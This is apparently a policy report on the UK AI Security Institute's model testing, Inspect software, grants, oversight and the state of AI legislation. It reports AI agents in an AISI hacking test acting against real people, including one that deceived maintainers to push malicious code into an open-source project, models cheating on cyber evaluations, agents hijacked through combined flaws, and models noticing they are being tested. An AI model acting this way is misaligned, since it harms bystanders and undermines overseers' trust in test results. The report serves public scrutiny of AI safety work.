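As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because of AISI. The nearest cases have other explanations. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview when AISI published its evaluation. When OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026, it still said it would arrange tests by government agencies. OpenAI later cited its own investigation when it concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

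Some short delays may have gone unnoticed, because AISI reports its findings privately and a company that spends three extra days repairing a filter has no need to announce it. But both sides had reason to publicize a clear case of a long delay, AISI to show its worth and the developer to show its caution. The lack of such a case after three years and more than 30 models suggests that AISI rarely causes long delays.

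### Effects inside government

AISI's findings can also protect people without changing a model, if they lead someone to strengthen a network before an attacker reaches it. The June 2026 government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes efforts to use frontier models to defend public bodies, and cites AISI's evaluations of Mythos and GPT-5.5 as evidence that the threat was growing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber-defence agency, helps run that work and has also worked directly with AISI on how defenders can use advanced AI.

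Ministers have relied on AISI too, for instance in answering a call to ban superintelligence. Burnham had received its warning about safety techniques before he called for international safeguards. Outside government, security experts widely cited the Mythos Preview findings, and Pinsent Masons discussed AISI's disclosures about misbehaving agents in an article that also advised businesses on patching their systems.

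But the government might have run the same defence trials on the strength of Anthropic's own announcement, so being cited does not show that AISI had an effect. AISI probably made the threat easier to believe, because it was not trying to sell officials the model. Any warnings it gave the security agencies in private would usually stay secret, so outsiders cannot check whether an agency acted on one.

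### Who else would have found the flaws

Sceptics can reasonably argue that developers would have found most of these faults anyway. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI recruited 16 scientists with relevant doctorates, who submitted 110 attacks. VentureBeat reported that 16 of those attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. By the time OpenAI launched Astra, it was also using automated attackers, and one part of that work took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip.

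Private companies can also test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Without AISI's help, the security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main set, compared with 34 for Sol.

A company's own staff can misjudge a weakness they already know about. In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents and took control of another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

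This is strong evidence for government testing, but the credit belongs to CAISI, the American institute. It could suggest that CAISI would have done some of AISI's work if AISI had not existed, though probably not all of it, because CAISI has much less money and the two institutes concentrated on different problems at OpenAI. CAISI looked for ways to hijack agents, while AISI worked on biological misuse. AISI probably led to some repairs in 2025 that would otherwise have come later or not at all, but we cannot tell how many from the public evidence.

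Developers could help to show whether AISI's testing has made their systems safer by comparing the flaws it finds with those their own teams find. Suppose a company's team finds 30 flaws and AISI, working separately, finds 12, of which 8 are on both lists. AISI has found 4 that the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The company's team found 8 of AISI's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 45 in total. The teams found 34 between them, which leaves about 11. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot. A company could publish these totals without describing the flaws.

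### When a test reassures too much

A government test could make people less safe if they trust a model more than the result justifies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw and that a short test detects it 60% of the time. A model that passes still has about a 9% chance of being flawed. That is less than half the original risk, but if businesses respond by using the model for three times as much sensitive work, the expected harm will be greater than if nobody had tested it.

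Politicians and companies have already cited tests in ways that could mislead, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Cabinet Office responded to concern about Mythos 5.1 by mentioning AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. A listener could easily have taken this as good news about Astra, but AISI's testers had seen it attack simulated software projects.

Good test results need to be interpreted with particular care. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, but warned that the model might act differently outside a simulation and that its tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra, found that the model mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

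AISI has done little to encourage false confidence. It does not certify models as safe, and most of its prominent findings make them look more dangerous. The risk of false confidence comes mainly from other people mentioning a test without saying what the testers found. As part of its access arrangements, AISI could ask developers to agree that anyone who advertises a test must also publish an AISI-approved summary of the result.

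## What grants, open tools and research funding can do without compulsion

Developers decide whether AISI sees an unreleased model and whether to fix the flaws it finds. But AISI also gives away its testing software, pays outside researchers and helps them get computing time, none of which requires a developer's consent. These measures compel nobody, and they have influence by making useful research cheaper or easier.

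| Lever | What the state supplies | Who changes what they do | Why they change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open software | Free code and instructions | People who test models | Building their own tools would take months |
| Grants | Money, and advice from AISI's scientists | Researchers | They can afford to work on a problem that few others would pay for |
| Computing | Time on large machines | University and non-profit teams | They can run experiments that would otherwise cost too much |

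Developers may use the software or the research too, but only if they expect to gain from it.

### How Inspect builds a test

AISI released Inspect, its free software for testing language models, in May 2024. Each test has three main parts, according to AISI's guide, *Inspect*. The dataset is a list of questions or tasks, with the right answers or instructions for marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, such as sending the model one question or letting it work through many steps with tools. The scorer marks the result by comparing text or having a model grade it.

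The guide's example is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. A model then checks whether the final answer matches "pantry", since the answer may be wordy. The tester can run the same test on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI by changing the model's name in the command.

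Shared software helps because small differences in procedure can greatly change a score. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, a tester who allows one attempt will report about 40%, while one who allows three attempts and counts any success will report about 78%. Testers using Inspect can still choose different rules, but anyone with the code and the detailed logs can see what the rules were and run the test again. Testers can also change one part at a time, for instance by keeping the questions and giving the model better tools.

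AISI reported in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and AISI released a new version on 23 November (*Inspect Evals*, 2026). Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own system and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and some other governments also use Inspect. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, called AISI's tools the most widely used "government-backed" ones in the world, a comparison that excludes tools from companies and universities.

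Apollo and METR are also two of the four private evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. AISI's software can therefore help test models that AISI has not been allowed to see, although AISI has no right to the results.

### The engineering around a test

A test of a dangerous ability needs more than a list of questions. On 18 June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which explains the rest of its system and links to the code where AISI has published it. The playbook has five layers:

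- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate keeps the model's actions contained, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect manages requests to the companies that host models, so that an organisation can audit them and control the cost.
- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale lets them run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

A university group can copy one layer of the design, and a new testing body can copy all of it, but they also copy any weaknesses in what they take. On 1 October, after disclosing that its test agents had acted against real people, AISI described security changes to its testing environment. Anyone who copied the June version may need to make similar changes.

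AISI has also released smaller tools. ControlArena, released in October 2025, is for experiments on keeping an AI system under control even if it is trying to cause harm. Inspect Scout and Transect help people understand long records of what an agent did. Optstop saves computing power by running each test only until the result is precise enough. By the usual approximation, estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts if the rate is near 50%, but only about 20 if it is near 95%. Using the same number of attempts for every task would therefore waste effort on some and leave others too uncertain.

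### Three grant schemes

AISI has run three main grant schemes, with different subjects and very different sums.

| Scheme | Total | Size of each grant | Dates | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4m, from the number and maximum size of grants | Up to £200,000 | Opened October 2024, awarded April 2025 | 20 projects, mostly led from universities |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | Opened March 2025, closed August 2025 | Not named on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 |
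| Alignment Project | Over £27m | £50,000 to £1m | Launched July 2025, awarded February 2026 | 60 projects in eight countries |

The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on AI in the settings where people use it. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* justified this focus on the grounds that risks depend on surrounding systems and infrastructure as well as on models, which is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about context. More than 300 groups applied, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Newton's Tree won a grant to study the use and oversight of language models in clinics, and Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won one to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents. The projects were to produce findings over the following 12 months.

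The Challenge Fund covered criminal and other misuse, protection of critical systems, and human oversight. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers promised to prioritise work that would not happen without the money and to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the March launch. But Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, shows that applications did not close until 1 August. AISI may have named the winners somewhere other than its blog.

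The Alignment Project, the largest of the three, funds research into how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI launched it with £15m and a group of public, private and charitable partners. On 19 February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian research institute CIFAR committed $1m for four Canadian projects.

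Researchers get advice as well as money. AISI assigns shortlisted applicants a sponsor who helps them improve the proposal. For the Alignment Project, this took four weeks. This support can draw in people from other fields, and it gives AISI some influence over what they study. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This protects public money but is hard on small groups that cannot pay their staff while they wait.

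### What the money has paid for so far

The clearest published result with Alignment Project funding is a warning about a training method called alignment midtraining. Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. Alignment midtraining is one proposed solution: before the usual training on examples, the model learns from a huge number of documents about how it should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

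The researchers invented a world in which the model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. They trained it on documents totalling 190 million tokens, which taught it to follow a charter of rules even though the ship that satisfied the charter cost on average about 50% more than the cheapest. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

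In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the difference. The documents also helped only partly with rules that the later examples did not demonstrate, raising the larger model's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%.

The experiments used invented settings, and real training is much more complicated. Baines and colleagues warned that their methods probably do not match current practice at the leading companies, and wrote that more openness would help settle the question. The grant paid for a careful experiment on public models, but the researchers still could not see what Anthropic or OpenAI does.

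A second piece of funded work is theoretical. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving (now AISI's chief scientist) and others, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, who picks the more convincing one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which acknowledges Alignment Project support, instead uses interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions one powerful system. The aim is for the checker to do far less work than finding the answer alone would take.

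Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. Multiplying two grids of numbers, each 1,000 by 1,000, takes about a billion multiplications by the standard method. To check somebody else's answer, you can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes about three million. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so 20 independent checks reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million, for about 6% of the original work. Nobody knows how to turn a question like "is this code safe to release?" into a calculation of this kind. Finding out which questions allow it is a long-term problem that a developer rushing to its next launch could easily neglect.

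AISI also paid the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to study rules and incentives for AI systems, including what happens when a designer can make a system forget. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Bergemann and others on how to encourage honesty and obedience when nobody knows an AI system's preferences or abilities. That paper very probably came from the project. It is an early sign that the grants are bringing in people who had other careers, but it is not yet evidence that their work makes any AI system safer.

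### Computing time as a grant

Access to computing can be worth as much to a research team as cash. If specialised chips cost £2 an hour each, a month-long experiment on 64 of them costs about £92,000, nearly half of the largest Challenge Fund grant. A team with free computing could spend that money on another researcher.

The state provides some computing power for research through Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol runs with government funding. Academics used it for *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), a paper on making generative models produce results that score well on a chosen measure. They also had support from a Google fellowship, American science funding and several British grants, so it is impossible to say how much of the work depended on Isambard-AI. The machine serves AI research generally, only part of which concerns the risks that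 AISI studies.

The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic agreed to supply computing when the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Researchers who rely on this support depend on a company's goodwill. Those with time on a public supercomputer can carry on if a developer withdraws its support, but they can use only models whose weights they have.

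### How much money this is

The three schemes total at most about £36m, a little over half of one year's AISI budget, for grants spread over more than a year. OpenAI contributed £5.6m of this, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total.

These are large sums for a small field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of this work, gave about $12m (around £9m) to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10m that developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. But ARIA, the government's research agency, put £59m into one programme, Safeguarded AI, which is more than all three AISI schemes combined.

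There is no reliable way to compare the grants with what developers spend on their own safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said the company invested "heavily" in this work but gave no total. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, well below the pay packages worth millions that many of AISI's staff turned down. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, questioned whether safety funding could keep up with the industry's rapid growth.

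AISI's own grant funding has also been uneven. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By mid-August, the website for AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although AISI still expected to run other academic grants. This uncertainty makes it hard for a laboratory to hire someone for three years.

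### Where the influence stops

The tools and grants do not depend on early access to models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, researchers could still use Inspect on any model they had access to, and the funded projects could continue. Baines and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models. The tools and grants therefore give Britain some influence that neither a developer nor the White House can easily take away.

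But grants cannot give outside researchers access to an unreleased model. OpenAI argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders can usefully explore theory and unfashionable ideas. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders least able to answer questions about the newest systems. Grant-funded research is also too slow to replace the early warning a test can give.

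Developers also have to build useful results into their products. If 10% of the 60 Alignment Project grants led to a useful safety method, and developers adopted half of those, the £27m would have paid for three adopted methods, at £9m each. Better funding decisions could raise the share of grants that succeed, but adoption depends on developers. They will adopt a method that also makes their models more reliable, but may ignore one that slows a model down or loses them customers. A law could require them to use a proven method, but it couldn't ensure that research produced one.

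### Fashion, public tests and subsidies

Researchers tend to study whatever funders will pay for. AISI's first scheme included workers' skills, privacy and misinformation, but the next one, after the institute changed its name, concentrated on security. Funders and recipients can also be connected. The Alignment Project gave a grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. AISI wrote that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but its announcement did not explain how it dealt with this connection.

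Some evidence counts against the charge that the funding follows fashion. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", pointing to information theory, game theory and cognitive science. AISI also supported an alternative to debate, a method its own chief scientist had helped to invent. The stronger complaint is that the funding lacked continuity. Three schemes with three themes in under two years encouraged researchers to follow the latest call for proposals, even if each call was sensible.

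A developer can also train its model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. A model that can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, will score about 68%. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on the open tests in Inspect Evals, but not to abandon Inspect, because testers can run secret questions on public software as long as the questions stay off the internet and the developer does not keep a copy when they are sent to its model. Testers need to keep replacing the secret questions, and they also need some public ones because secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to check.

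The hardest objection to answer is that taxpayers are paying for research that rich companies should fund. Companies do fund some outside work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives external researchers money and access to the company's models. But a researcher who depends on one developer may hesitate to publish evidence that the developer's favourite method breaks easily. Public grants can offer more independence, and OpenAI has said that its contribution to the Alignment Project does not influence which projects AISI chooses.

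Some research is worth doing even though no single company would pay for it. If a project costs £1m and would be worth £400,000 to each of five developers, none of them gains by funding it alone, but together they would get £2m of value for £1m. This is a good reason for the developers to share the cost, but a much weaker one for taxpayers to bear it. AISI can ask developers to contribute, as OpenAI did, but a compulsory levy would need an Act of Parliament.

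## Who checks the institute

AISI decides which models to test, which researchers to fund and how much of its findings to publish. Ministers answer to Parliament for these decisions, but MPs and the public cannot see much of the evidence behind them. AISI's own conduct came into question in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in one of its tests acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

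### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. Staff had been running hacking exercises on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they reviewed the records and found that in 122 runs with seven models, agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and the first was on 25 July.

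In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and deceived people to get it approved. A project maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. Agents also interacted with other users of GitHub, the website that hosts the project. AISI reported that some actions had limited real-world effects, but it found no evidence of harm.

AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended. That is true of the total, but it hides a large difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

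AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters to test the models' full capabilities. It had no system for monitoring the runs live and had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, making it look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

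It had new reasons to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the same day, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then agents had been misbehaving on and off for three days. AISI told GitHub and the others affected, and had published its report by 6 August. It might not have been able to keep the incident secret, since it had to warn so many people. But AISI also admitted mistakes in the report that outsiders could hardly have discovered, such as the badly configured task.

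AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI called a first phase.

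### The October follow-up

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model acted as it did. In simulated replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often claimed on poor evidence that its targets were part of the exercise. It also kept attacking in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task.

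In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. Järviniemi and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only hacking exercises and relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasons.

Anthropic ran a separate analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This supports AISI's finding, although the two teams shared results as they worked.

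Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising a test. AISI would not confidently credit the training, though a tester anxious to please Anthropic could easily have done so.

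All six authors work for AISI, however, and their paper covers the model's failings but not AISI's own decisions. AISI has asked METR to review the incident independently and was giving it the records, but METR does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026. Although METR knows the subject well, it also works with AISI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* points out, and it built its testing platform on AISI's software. A METR review would be much better than none, but a reviewer with fewer ties to AISI would be more convincing.

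### Whether a tester that needs permission can be independent

Developers can refuse AISI access, though they cannot threaten its funding, and ministers have an interest in staying on good terms with them. Peter Kyle said in 2025 that the government's work on AI risks was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

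Private evaluators also need permission, and companies can limit what they examine and publish. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited it to one week of the two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and that the groups could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

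METR got better terms from Anthropic. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a tester that depends on a company's consent can still contradict the company in public.

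The detailed terms of AISI's own tests are not public, so outsiders do not know whether a developer can cut or delay what AISI publishes. AISI's record is fairly reassuring. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, and in October that Mythos 5 was the worst of the eight models it compared. But Mythos 5's part in the incident was already public by then, and outsiders could not tell if AISI had softened or dropped a finding to keep a developer happy.

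### Answering to Parliament

AISI's director answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Select committees can question officials, but under long-standing government guidance those officials speak on behalf of their ministers, and the questioning works best when MPs already know what to ask.

Byrne told de Zoete in his September letter that the Business and Trade Committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and work, and that the delay was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Byrne's committee scrutinises the business department, and the government had moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July, the month of the committee's request. The move may help explain the delay, but it also shows how easily AISI can be left with no committee clearly responsible for scrutinising it.

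De Zoete wrote to Byrne about access to models that month, but the developers were more forthcoming when they appeared before the same committee that autumn. OpenAI's representative told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

MPs also missed an opportunity to ask about AISI's incident. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the Hugging Face attack meant for Britain's safety framework and whether the rules on reporting incidents were adequate. AISI's incident had been public for about a month, but neither her letter nor Byrne's mentions it.

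AISI's most important advice can also reach MPs second-hand. At the end of November, Burnham read out passages from a letter AISI had sent him to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs, and announced a new Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The new committee may help ministers coordinate, but its members are the ministers AISI already works for.

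### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Ministers say that commercial and security sensitivities prevent them from listing the models AISI tests, but they named GPT-6 Astra in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Indian Express reported that the October announcement did not specify all the models under test. By naming only some models, the government can announce good news about access and withhold the rest.

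The October study also contains incidental news about AISI's access to Anthropic's models. It includes results for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which AISI reportedly could not test when Anthropic launched them. AISI ran both with their hacking filters off and could read their full reasoning, so Anthropic must have given it special access by November at the latest. The study was therefore more informative than the minister's announcement about whether the September dispute was over.

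There are good reasons for some secrecy, but most of them expire.

| What AISI keeps secret | Good reason for secrecy | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| That it has an unreleased model | Rivals could learn that a launch is near | On launch day |
| How it broke a safeguard | Attackers could copy the method | When the developer has fixed the flaw, if it can |
| Classified knowledge about weapons | It could help someone build one | Perhaps never |
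| How long it had to test a model | The date could give away the launch | On launch day |
| That a developer refused access | Publicity could sour relations | No clear date |

Defenders of AISI can fairly say that developers give it access in return for secrecy, but this is a better reason to withhold the details of a flaw than to withhold the fact that a test took place. Secrecy also hides weak tests, warnings that a developer ignored and AISI's own mistakes, and makes it impossible to calculate how often companies refuse access.

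AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act covers it. Anyone can ask for its records and complain to the Information Commissioner if it refuses. But the act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information that a company supplied in confidence, and these could cover most of what people want to know about a test.

### Past employers and future ones

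Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them learned how at a company that makes one. Some of AISI's leaders came from such companies. If AISI refused to hire from them, it would have fewer conflicts of interest but would also miss more flaws.

AISI does not appear to have published its own conflict-of-interest rules, or figures on where its staff go when they leave. Its civil servants must follow the ordinary civil service rules. They must declare shares and other business interests that they could advance through their work, and their department can tell them to sell. For up to two years after leaving, they may need permission to take an outside job, for example if they have dealt with the new employer or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. The department can require them to wait before starting or ban them from lobbying.

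These rules deal better with shares than with the prospect of a job at a developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester owns £100,000 of a developer's shares and a harsh report would cut their value by 2%, a loss of £2,000. If the same report lowered the tester's chance of a £2m job there by five percentage points, the expected loss would be £100,000, and it would not appear on any declaration form. A harsh report could also improve the tester's chances, because developers hire people who are good at finding flaws. The pressure is probably greater on senior staff, who negotiate access and decide how to word the conclusions.

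MPs raised a similar problem in September 2026 over Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of the research agency ARIA. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned the company. He resigned from ARIA within days.

The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked the business secretary what checks his department had made and whether it would publish them. Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for this kind of arrangement. Clifford's case concerned ARIA, not AISI, but the arrangement would work even less well for a tester. AISI compares rival models, so someone with an interest in OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. They would have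 to stay out of tests of both companies' models, and perhaps of every other developer's.

### Checks that need no new law

AISI could publish a register of its tests, adding each entry a few months after the model's release. An entry could give the dates and kind of access, the number of serious flaws AISI reported and how many the developer fixed. The register could also list models that AISI asked for and did not get. If existing agreements forbid this, AISI could publish yearly totals and ask for better terms when it renews them. A developer could refuse, but it would have to explain to ministers why it wanted to keep even the existence of a test secret.

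A more detailed private register would help AISI too. The SC Media opinion article *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should "leave a receipt", so that a tester who later discovers a faulty set-up can tell which results it affected. AISI has been checking its past tests for behaviour like that seen in July, and complete records of each set-up and who approved it make such checks much easier.

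AISI could also ask every developer for the right to say when the company has removed something and whether it mattered, as METR could with Anthropic. It could publish its rules on interests, its senior staff's declarations of interests, and yearly figures on how many staff move to and from developers. None of this would reveal how to break a model's safeguards.

Outsiders could check the rest. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see departments' records. It could find out whether AISI follows its own procedures and what happens to its warnings, though it could not judge whether a jailbreak was dangerous. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, could check classified findings. Existing law lets the committee and the prime minister agree to add other security work to the committee's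 remit, so Burnham could offer it oversight of AISI without a new act.

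## Whether expertise has led to legislation

None of those checks needs a new act, but DSIT set up AISI partly so that governments would understand AI well enough to regulate it. By early December 2026 AISI had been testing models for about three years, and Parliament had not passed a law on frontier AI.

### What governments promised and did

The government decided to hold off on legislation before AISI existed. In March 2023, a month before announcing its taskforce, the Conservative government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI and proposed no immediate law. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider those principles later, when Parliament had time, but the Conservatives lost office in July 2024 without introducing one.

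Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Sobel quotes, committed the party to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, the Labour government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those companies, but its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

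A year later an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release compulsory. In her July 2025 answer, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark promised AI legislation. She tied it to the manifesto but did not say whether it would require testing. A science minister also said that developers might continue to submit models voluntarily, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. That remark may have come before Clark's promise, so it is weak evidence that the government had changed its mind.

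By December 2025 there was still no bill, which Sobel blamed on "competing priorities". The 2026 King's Speech does not seem to have included one either. On 20 May, early in the new session, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson asked Narayan, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan, which is mainly about using AI for growth.

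Ministers became more open to legislation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, Narayan declined to rule out compulsory testing. Chi Onwurah asked him in a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

In his speech of 12 October, he promised legislation "wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to ITPro, but he had no power to enforce this. His practical plans were to extend two pilot schemes that had found and fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, and to look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Budget at the end of the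 month added money, including £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, as The Straits Times reported.

In November a Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers and Law. The government does not appear to have agreed by early December, which left the cyber bill as the only legislation in progress that might give ministers new powers over frontier developers.

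### Whom the cyber bill would bind

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and it originally had no special rules for AI.

Ministers defended that choice at first. At a committee hearing on 5 February 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, an MP proposed amendments on reporting AI risks. The minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic", that singling out AI would give it undue priority over other sources of risk, and that the government was already working on AI risks, not least through AISI. The MP withdrew the amendments. Eight months later, the government added its own AI clause.

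The Commons finished its first round of work on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted by 255 to 77 against making ministers publish a strategy on the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. The House of Lords then added the AI clause, and MPs debated the bill again in the autumn, probably on 24 November. It had not become law by 1 December, when 10 Downing Street said that the government "will pass" it and would table another amendment, so its text was not yet final.

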